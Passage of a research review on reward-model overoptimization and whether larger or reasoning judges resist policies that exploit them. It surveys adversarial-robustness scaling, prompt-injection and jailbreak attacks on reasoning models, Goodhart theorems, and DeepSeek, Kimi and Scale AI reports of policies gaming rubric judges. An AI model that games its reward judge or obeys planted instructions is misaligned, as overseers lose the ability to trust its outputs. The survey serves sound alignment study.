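Researchers had asked the same question about image classifiers before they asked it about language models. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 classifiers and fitted the best accuracy under attack with

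$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{training compute})^{0.01}.$$

With such a small exponent, ten times the compute gives only about a 2% relative increase in accuracy, for example from 70% to 71.6%. Raising the best published accuracy at the time, 71%, to 90% would take roughly 20 billion times as much compute. This estimate is rough because the exponent is rounded and the data cover just two orders of magnitude.

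Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used compute more efficiently and reached 74% accuracy in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their scaling laws also accounted for the amount and quality of training data. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, around a billion times as many as their best model used.

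People also labeled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that part of the apparent failure came from the test itself. The same problem can arise with judges, since an answer optimized for a high score may actually be better. An attack study therefore has to check that the original verdict is still correct after the attack, which Howe and colleagues did by hand on a sample for most of their tasks.

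Later results on images are somewhat more encouraging. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues enlarged the model and its training data and raised accuracy under attack on the larger ImageNet dataset by more than ten percentage points, to 71%. The attacker could change each pixel only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 tests. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) still described the problem as unsolved even on CIFAR-10.

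Programs that play Go provide a closer comparison with policies. Howe and colleagues cite *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat a program that played better than any human. The opponents were otherwise weak players, but they won by drawing the program into serious blunders. The vulnerability persisted in versions of the program that had trained against the attack.

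These opponents could make only legal moves, whereas an attacker can add nonsense to a text, and they learned through reinforcement learning which moves worked. The program was far more capable overall than the opponents that beat it. Their wins are strong evidence that a capability gap does not by itself protect a model from an opponent that trains against it. They are weaker evidence about how often ordinary training would find such errors in a judge, because the opponents were trained only to beat one fixed program.

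### Longer reasoning

A developer can also give a model more computation for each decision. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They varied only how long each model reasoned, without adversarially training either one for these tasks.

In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42, or the right answer plus one. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. In some tests it rose at first, apparently because a model that barely reasons can't follow the attacker's more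 complicated instructions. The researchers found a similar decline when they planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level transferred less often to levels with more reasoning, succeeding 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

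More reasoning did not help much when the rule was unclear. In one test, an attacker rephrased harmful requests until their purpose was no longer obvious, and succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think this reflects disagreement about what the rules forbid. They compare the model to a judge in court, who can use extra time to apply a clear law better but not to make a vague law clear. Reward models and AI judges often have to apply similarly vague standards, such as when deciding which of two stories is better.

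Attackers can also make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that does this, and it worked particularly well against o1-mini. Something similar may have happened to the judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, whose written assessments became much shorter as the policy learned to exploit it. Zaremba and colleagues also found that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it had become stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning helps on average, but a developer can't assume that a long assessment is reliable.

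Open models show a similar pattern. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 7B to 32B parameters, limiting their reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the share of planted instructions that one 32B model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning again made little difference on harmful requests.

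Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning is more likely to contain something the attacker wants, such as a secret password. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing it, the chance is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This matters less for a judge whose verdict alone sets the reward, but if the policy sees the judge's reasoning, it might learn what the judge checks and overlooks.

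Attacks on images were again harder to resist. McDonald and colleagues report that the most reasoning Zaremba and colleagues tested with a version of o1 that accepts images lowered the success rate of one set of attacks only from 46% to 39%. They propose that reasoning helps only if a model can still interpret the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. To test this, they told three models to disregard any text in an image, then used gradients to make each model repeat that text. The instruction did not help a model without adversarial training, made little difference to one with a moderate amount, and made the attack much harder on the one with the most.

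If this idea also applies to text, reasoning and adversarial training would work together, and reasoning would help a judge least on outputs very different from its training data. That would fit the poor results of reasoning judges in the creative-writing experiments. However, McDonald and colleagues tested attacks on images, and a language model's stories are far less unfamiliar to a judge than images altered pixel by pixel.

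Studies of much larger models found similar results for both size and reasoning. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports attacks on ten frontier models from eight developers, in which the attacker adapted its requests over several turns of conversation. The attacks succeeded on 83.9% of the harmful behaviours tested, with rates for individual models ranging from 42% to 100%. Larger models were not systematically more robust, but the developers also trained their models differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The comparison for reasoning is better controlled because the researchers ran the same model with and without extended reasoning. The model was substantially harder to attack when it used extended reasoning.

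## Theory: when a better proxy is enough and when it is not

In most of the controlled experiments, larger judges delayed overoptimization, but attackers still found errors in judges of every size. Mathematical models help explain how both can happen. If a judge's errors are independent noise, any improvement in the judge improves the results of optimization at every level of pressure. But a judge that is nearly perfect on average can still ruin a policy optimized against it if its errors cluster among the outputs it scores highest.

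### Independent noise

In the regressional case, with normally distributed quality and noise, expected quality rises linearly with the proxy score. The slope is 0.5 if the noise variance equals the quality variance, and 0.8 if the noise variance is a quarter of the quality variance. A better judge makes the slope steeper, and expected quality never starts to fall as the proxy score increases.

The table shows what this means for best-of-n, with quality in standard deviations.

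| Number of draws | Perfect judge | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 3.44 |

Selecting with the less noisy judge gives 26% more quality than selecting with the noisier one at every n. More search can make up the difference, since about 800 draws with the noisier judge give the same quality as 100 with the other. If all errors were like this, developers would never need to stop optimizing.

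### Errors that vary with quality

It matters a great deal whether the judge's errors are independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example where the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, but their spread varies with quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores outputs more than one standard deviation from the average exactly right, but on outputs closer to the average its errors have a standard deviation of 2.

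If a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, their average quality works out at 0.74 for a threshold of 1, 0.57 for 2 and 0.34 for 3. Quality falls because an error of 3 on a mediocre output is much more common than a true quality of 3, so mediocre outputs with large errors displace excellent ones. At extreme thresholds the average rises slowly back towards 1 (the paper gives this limit as 0), because an output with a quality near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a biased judge or wild errors.

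Kwa and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the proxy scores of the starting policy's outputs have a finite mean and are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget exceeds the target on average. If true quality is light-tailed, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's as the budget shrinks to zero. The theorem also requires that the score depend only on the finished text, as it usually does when a judge scores a language model's answer.

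The proof constructs a policy that behaves normally except that it produces outputs scoring above t with probability c/t. These outputs add at least about c to the average score, however large t is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score}>t)},$$

which shrinks to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. For instance, let the chance of a score above t be $1/t^3$, and take c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The policy then writes a hugely overrated output once in 100,000 times. Its average proxy score rises by about 10 or more, and its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

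The result reverses if the errors and quality are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, so that the expected quality of the best policy under the KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens. A similar contrast appears when a developer uses no KL penalty and instead accepts outputs that score above a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises.

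The theorem shows that bad low-KL policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. To test whether the problem arises in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4B and 7B parameters. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the 7B one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the 7B model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also used a gradient-based attack to search for high-scoring strings. The best string was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

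These measurements suggest light tails, but they are of scores, not errors, and two models trained differently can't show whether tails change with size. A developer can also rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of scores, but this isn't enough to prevent overoptimization, since the answer-only judges that failed at 14B gave scores from 0 to 9. Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimization occurred in the 2022 experiments because errors and quality were not independent.

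### Rare errors

Even a bounded error can do great harm if the judge scores a bad output above everything else. Suppose this is true of one in a million of the starting policy's outputs. The chance that n draws include at least one such output is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n.$$

The chance of drawing the error at least once is about 0.1% in a thousand draws and 63% in a million. A best-of-1,000 experiment on a few hundred prompts would probably miss the error, while best-of-a-million sampling would select it on most prompts.

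If a larger judge made these errors a thousand times less often, the developer could take a thousand times as many draws at the same risk. By the best-of-n formula, that allows about 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) of extra optimization. Because best-of-n needs so many draws to go further, this might be enough to avoid the errors in practice, but with enough optimization the outcome would be the same.

Reinforcement learning can find an error in the judge much sooner than best-of-n because it needn't find the whole error at once. Suppose an output fools the judge completely if it combines four habits, such as a confident tone and a false claim to have checked the answer. If each habit occurs independently in one output in 32, all four occur together in about one in a million, and best-of-n has to sample that full combination. But if each habit raises the score a little by itself, training can reinforce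 them one at a time, and a few hundred samples might be enough for the policy to start learning them. Reinforcement learning has no such advantage if only the complete combination raises the score.

A KL penalty helps only if the error's advantage in score is small compared with its rarity. Suppose all ordinary outputs score the same and a rare output with probability p scores Δ higher. Under the ideal solution to the penalized problem, the odds of the rare output become

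$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

With p at one in a million, β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the policy produces the overrated output more than 99% of the time. If the error is a thousand times rarer, that share falls to about a third. The penalty and the better judge both contribute to this drop, but at β = 0.1, an extra 0.7 points of overrating would cancel the thousandfold reduction in frequency.

### Low average error

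Developers usually train a judge to have a low average error, and average error places only a loose limit on what optimization can do. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the judge's scores over the starting policy's outputs. Under best-of-n, outputs at the top of the ranking become up to n times as likely. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then shows that the judge can overrate the chosen output, on average, by at most

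$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}} \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}.$$

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17ε√n, so the growth with √n is not just an artefact of a crude bound. In these cases, the starting policy gives one answer a probability of at least 3/n, so n draws include it more than 95% of the time. Because the answer is rare, a large error on it adds little to the average.

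A developer who takes a hundred times as many draws would need a judge with a tenth of the error to keep this worst case fixed. Each additional nat of best-of-n optimization requires reducing the error, ε, by about 40%. If a judge improves slowly with size and its errors happen to fall in the worst places, growing optimization pressure could therefore outweigh the improvement.

A proxy's error can be small compared with the largest reward and still add up in a task with many steps, because the agent can collect it on every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can pursue a valuable final goal or stay at an instrumental one, which is useful only as a means. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. Suppose the final goal gives a reward of 100 but the agent can reach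 it only once in 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. The proxy gives 5 for every step at the instrumental goal, so the agent stays there and never does anything of value.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that a proxy can almost never be good enough to be safe for every optimizer, in a strict sense. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks the two in the opposite order. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. If the set of available policies includes all small variations around some policy, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives all those policies the same value.

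A judge that ranks every output correctly can still rank policies wrongly, because policies can randomize and expected reward is linear in how often a policy produces each output. Suppose three outputs have true qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1, and a judge scores them 0, 0.4 and 1, which is the correct order. A policy that flips a coin between the worst and best outputs averages 0.5 on both measures. The judge therefore scores it above a policy that always writes the middle output (0.5 against 0.4), even though its true quality is lower (0.5 against 0.6). To avoid every such reversal, the judge would have to get the relative spacing of the scores right as well as their order.

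Excluding policies with low proxy scores doesn't rule out hacking, because small variations remain among those with high scores. But for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, useful unhackable proxies exist. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If three rooms matter equally and the proxy counts only two of them, switching which rooms the robot cleans can't raise the proxy score while lowering the true score. If the proxy counts only one room, the robot may clean that room and neglect the other two, which together matter more.

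The theorem rules out a perfect judge, but it gives little indication of how much harm an imperfect one will do. In the example of the three outputs, best-of-n would never reduce expected quality, because the judge ranks individual outputs correctly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The theorem gives no reason to expect larger judges to fail as badly as smaller ones.

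*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more forgiving definition of reward hacking. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition excludes some cases of overoptimization, because a policy's true reward can fall far below its peak and still be higher than the base policy's.

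A correlation does provide a guarantee, as long as optimization is limited. Measure quality and proxy score in standard deviations from their averages over the base policy's outputs, and let r be their correlation. If an optimized policy has an average proxy score of S, its average quality is at least

$$\frac{S-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\chi}{r}, \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

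Here χ measures how unevenly optimization has changed the probabilities of outputs. The proof splits the proxy score into a part proportional to quality and a remainder uncorrelated with quality. It then assumes that optimization has raised the remainder as much as is possible for the given χ. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

With normally distributed proxy scores, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement over the base policy up to just under 60 draws, or about 3 nats. A correlation of 0.99 extends the guarantee to a little over 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. A better judge therefore extends the guarantee to more draws, even if its errors are as unhelpful as possible. Beyond the limit, quality may continue to rise, as it does with independent noise, but the correlation no longer guarantees an improvement.

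### Omitted features

A judge's score may also omit something people care about, either because the training data never recorded it or because a single answer doesn't reveal it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes that compete for limited resources. The proxy rises with some of them and leaves out at least one.

Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement can pass through a state where all four are at 5, which raises the total to 20. If it continues until revenue and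 engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, the total falls to about 14.1.

Optimization must drive every omitted attribute to its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards. That would raise the proxy's value, so the original state could not have been optimal for the proxy.

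Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when this makes people arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to meet the first requirement. When both requirements are met, the loss occurs whatever algorithm the system uses.

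The result depends on the proxy giving an attribute no weight at all. In the recommender example, if the proxy gives diversity and well-being a fifth of their proper weight, the system ends at a total of 16.6 out of a possible 20, slightly better than where it started. At half the proper weight, it reaches 19.0. In a smooth problem like this one, a somewhat better proxy prevents most of the damage. A larger judge helps if it detects features that a smaller one missed, but it still can't use information it never receives. For example, a judge that compares only two stories at a time has no access to the other stories the policy has written.

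Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold constant the attributes the proxy omits, or people could revise the proxy as conditions change, as long as the system doesn't move too far between revisions. But a judge revised to keep up with one policy may miss the mistakes another would make. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) found in simple control tasks that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new policy from scratch.

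### The information needed for a safe objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed proxy must contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent to optimize. Their proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They define a catastrophe as an expected result below a chosen safety threshold. This threshold is above the expected result of optimizing an arbitrary reward and no higher than that of acting without any information.

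To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. V is the safety threshold, v is roughly the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward plus an allowance for its variability, and Bern denotes a yes-or-no variable with the given probability of yes. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over possible environments.

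The proof is easiest to follow in a simplified case where each outcome is either safe or unsafe. The outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the outcome that the proxy scores highest in each group must usually be safe. Ensuring this takes separate information for each group, so the total is the amount for one group multiplied by 1/p.

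With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, one group requires about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the total is 2.3 million bits. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so learning from comparisons alone would take millions of them. That is still a tiny fraction of the data developers use to pretrain a language model. The researchers expect far larger totals because they imagine each outcome as a long history of events, perhaps terabytes in size, with millions or billions of these histories needed to cover what might be attainable.

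The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. But pretrained judges are useful because they generalize. To allow for this, Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes grouped into cells, with perfect generalization within each cell and none between cells. They argue that just as much information may still be required, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A broad cell such as "the power grid keeps working" seems likely to contain something attainable in almost any environment. Then p would be close to 1 and the large multiplier would disappear. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the main dispute, which is how well a judge generalizes about unfamiliar outcomes.

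They also prove that, no matter how few bits a designer can supply, some proxy combined with some positive amount of optimization pressure improves on acting without information. The proof assumes only that some policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ in value. A weak judge can therefore be useful at low pressure even if it would be catastrophic at high pressure.

### The best number of draws

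Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study when an imperfect judge gives this kind of limited benefit. Their policy is a linear regression model that draws k predictions, and selection favours those closest to the judge's estimate of the right answer. If that estimate is close enough to the truth, more draws always reduce the error. If it is far enough off, the error is lowest at a finite k, and further draws can increase it.

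In a one-dimensional version, the policy's guesses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the right answer is 1. A judge that scores guesses by their closeness to 10 will choose the largest one. The expected squared error of the chosen guess is 2.0 with one draw, 0.47 with five, 0.63 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. The error falls at first because the chosen guess moves towards 1, then rises because it moves too far past 1. If the judge instead scores guesses by their closeness to 1.1, the error keeps falling towards 0.01 as the number of draws grows.

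In Halder and Pehlevan's model, when the judge has the exact answer, the error falls in proportion to 1/k², since the closest of k guesses typically lies at a distance proportional to 1/k. When the number of draws is limited, the best judge generally differs from the truth, because it can compensate for the policy's bias. In the example, a judge that slightly overstates the answer may help a policy whose guesses are too low. Halder and Pehlevan also ran experiments with language models, but they regard these as qualitative support and not as measurements of the theory's parameters.

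Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take a more general approach to best-of-n. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile u of the judge's ranking. The expected quality of the chosen output is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As n grows, the weight moves towards the top percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that expected quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single turning point would make the best n much easier to find from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

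Their theorem allows any bounded true reward, but its conclusion fails for some of them. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Under best-of-n, expected quality is then 0.90 at ten draws, 0.10 at a thousand and 0.63 at ten thousand, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as rank increases. The riddle in the 2022 experiments, where the gold score fell and later recovered, suggests that single prompts can violate this condition even if averages over many prompts look smooth.

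Whether best-of-n resists overoptimization therefore depends mainly on whether quality keeps rising through the part of the judge's ranking that selection reaches. With a thousand draws, the selected output more often than not comes from the top thousandth of the ranking, where even a large error hardly affects the judge's accuracy on random pairs. Reinforcement learning also produces outputs that the starting policy would almost never write, so the judge must rank those correctly too.

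None of these theorems connects that property to a judge's size. The best indirect evidence that size improves it is the fitted curves from 2022, where the gold score kept rising under more optimization pressure when the reward model was larger. But best-of-n in that study stopped at 60,000 samples, so the curves contain almost no information about errors that occur once in a million outputs.

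## Reports from frontier training, and the dispute over what they show

Companies that train frontier models use judges far larger than most of those in the controlled experiments. An ideal test at this scale would train one policy against judges of several sizes, continue past the point where output quality peaks, and have people rate the outputs throughout. Frick and colleagues tested reward models with up to 340B parameters and collected human votes, but they got only one result per reward model, after mild optimization. Developers' reports mostly describe which rewards they chose and how well the finished model performed, though a few also mention what went wrong.

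### DeepSeek's rules and reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes the first widely used reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, only on problems with checkable answers. Simple rules compared the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran a program on test cases. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in all, and its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

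This decision applied only to reasoning tasks. For other requests, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1, plus a layer that outputs a score. R1 has 671B parameters and uses 37B of them for each token. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, supplied the labels for 66,000 comparisons. DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

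The policy exploited this reward model anyway. DeepSeek published a plot in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming contests falls. The company found that longer training against the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, and used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. If each step again produced 512 answers, the reward models scored at most about 205,000 answers.

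This is evidence that a very large judge can still fail, since the reward model has 671B parameters, almost 50 times as many as the 14B judges that failed in the controlled experiments. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Codeforces measures programming, while DeepSeek trained the reward model on prompts that needed no elaborate reasoning, so the policy may have lost some programming skill while its everyday answers kept getting better. DeepSeek also had fewer comparisons than the 90,000 that Gao and colleagues used for reward models of 3B parameters or less, so the amount of data may have been the limit. And without a smaller reward model for comparison, we can't tell from the plot whether size delayed the problem.

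A week after its release, R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking, which is based on human votes. Stopping early evidently left DeepSeek with a good model, but the ranking does not show what another thousand steps would have done. R1 also scored 92.3% on Arena-Hard, but that result is less independent because DeepSeek had used the benchmark's prompt format to label its preference data.

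### The growing use of generative judges

DeepSeek was trying to make its judges harder to exploit before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding the reasoning behind each score to the reward model's preference data. DeepSeek believes this reduces the risk of reward hacking in certain tasks.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), rules still supply the main reward for reasoning and tool-use tasks, but a generative reward model, which writes out its judgments, now scores everything else against a rubric specific to each prompt. DeepSeek also merged the different kinds of training into one stage that ran for thousands of steps, so this model seems to have been used for much longer than the reward models in R1's training.

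Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had already gone further with a model it released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training that combines checkable rewards with what Moonshot calls a self-critique rubric reward, so the model also learns from evaluating its own outputs. Moonshot's Kimi website lists writing a research report as an example of a task for this second reward. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, the model compares pairs of its own answers.

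DeepSeek adopted a similar design in June 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself acts as the judge, using a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and writing together. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek attributes "highly robust scoring" to the judge's ability to use the policy's own reasoning, but gives no figures alongside this claim. It adds that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

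The new design answers one of DeepSeek's two objections from 2025. The judge changes whenever the policy does, so there is no separate reward model to retrain. The other objection was that policies exploit learned judges, and evidence from outside DeepSeek suggests this may still be a problem. In Zhou's mathematics experiments, models from 1.7B to 14B parameters learned to accept far more of their own wrong answers. *RLVP* (2026) covers another test in which one model was both policy and critic. The critic was fairly good at finding violations of a task's intent in finished transcripts, with an F1 score of 0.63, where 1 would mean no missed violations and no false alarms, but it collapsed when used as a training reward. A critic that judges finished work accurately is therefore not necessarily safe to use as a reward, though DeepSeek's models may do better because they are much larger and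 are trained specifically to judge.

### A stronger judge and a panel of frontier models

The data company Scale AI published a better-controlled comparison, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in May 2026. Its researchers trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge, keeping all other settings the same. For each prompt, the judge checked an answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

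The researchers looked at the criteria that a policy had learned to satisfy, according to its judge, since the previous check 25 steps earlier. They counted the judge's credit for a criterion as undeserved only if all three panel members rejected it. The table also gives each judge's agreement with the panel's majority before training.

| Questions | Judge used in training | Agreement with panel | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
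|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the policy was trained against GPT-4o-mini, the proxy score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, but the two scores stayed close together when it was trained against gpt-oss-120b. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were similar. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

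The steady 15 to 28% under the stronger judge is hard to interpret because new credits include a disproportionate share of doubtful cases. If a judge credits a borderline criterion at random half the time, that criterion will count as newly credited at a quarter of the checks even if the policy never changes. A criterion that the answer clearly satisfies will never count as new after the first check. I would put more weight on the trend than on the level, and there was no upward trend under gpt-oss-120b.

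The better judge seems to have made the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs, about seven times as many with GPT-4o-mini as with gpt-oss-120b. In the most common type, about a third of the cases, the judge credited a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only one. For example, a criterion might ask for a drug's dose and how long to take it, and the judge would accept the dose alone. The mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each failure, so the categories depend partly on its interpretation.

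The researchers also measured agreement with the panel for judges that they didn't use in training, which allows one comparison of size within a family. Going from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b raised agreement from 90.4% to 92.1% on medicine and from 90.8% to 92.1% on science. A 30B Qwen3 model reached only 61.9% and 67.5%, mostly because it gave too much credit. As in the benchmark tests, model family mattered more than parameter count.

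### Errors in the rubric itself

A more accurate judge applies a rubric more faithfully, but the rubric may leave things out. Scale AI's researchers tested for this by asking strong judges to compare answers from before and after training. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, even when it had trained against the stronger judge, while judges that did not see the rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

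The way the reward adds up makes this easy to understand. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so the reward was

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it satisfied and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric lists five facts of equal weight. A short, accurate answer with three of them scores 0.6. A long answer with all five and four false statements scores 1, unless one of the criteria happens to cover the false statements. A judge that never made a mistake would give exactly these scores.

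The researchers found that answers that met the rewarded criteria tended to be longer, make more claims, and get lower ratings from judges that didn't use the rubric, though they describe this evidence as correlational. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so their preference for the original answers doesn't prove that people would agree. But if those judges are right, the classical worry about overoptimization still applies in this modern setting, because the judge applied the rubric correctly and optimizing for an incomplete rubric still made the answers worse overall.

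All eleven models tested in *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) wrote rubrics that could be exploited, though some did clearly better than others. The rubrics were for requests that no honest answer can fully satisfy, for instance because the evidence for the desired conclusion doesn't exist, and an honest answer has to admit this. An attacker then wrote answers designed to score well on each rubric, and succeeded on 8 to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubrics.

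### Why developers' reports can't isolate judge size

Between R1 and V4, DeepSeek made its models larger, switched from numerical scores to written judgments, introduced rubrics and changed its training tasks. In V4 it also replaced its final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from specialized models. Any of these changes could have improved the finished model. When the judge and the policy are the same network, enlarging one also enlarges the other.

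A finished model is also weak evidence of what would have happened with more training. Suppose one developer has a fragile judge and stops after 400 steps, and another has a robust judge and stops after 4,000 because the money ran out. Neither model will show signs of overoptimization. To compare the judges, the developers would have to train past their normal stopping points and publish the results.

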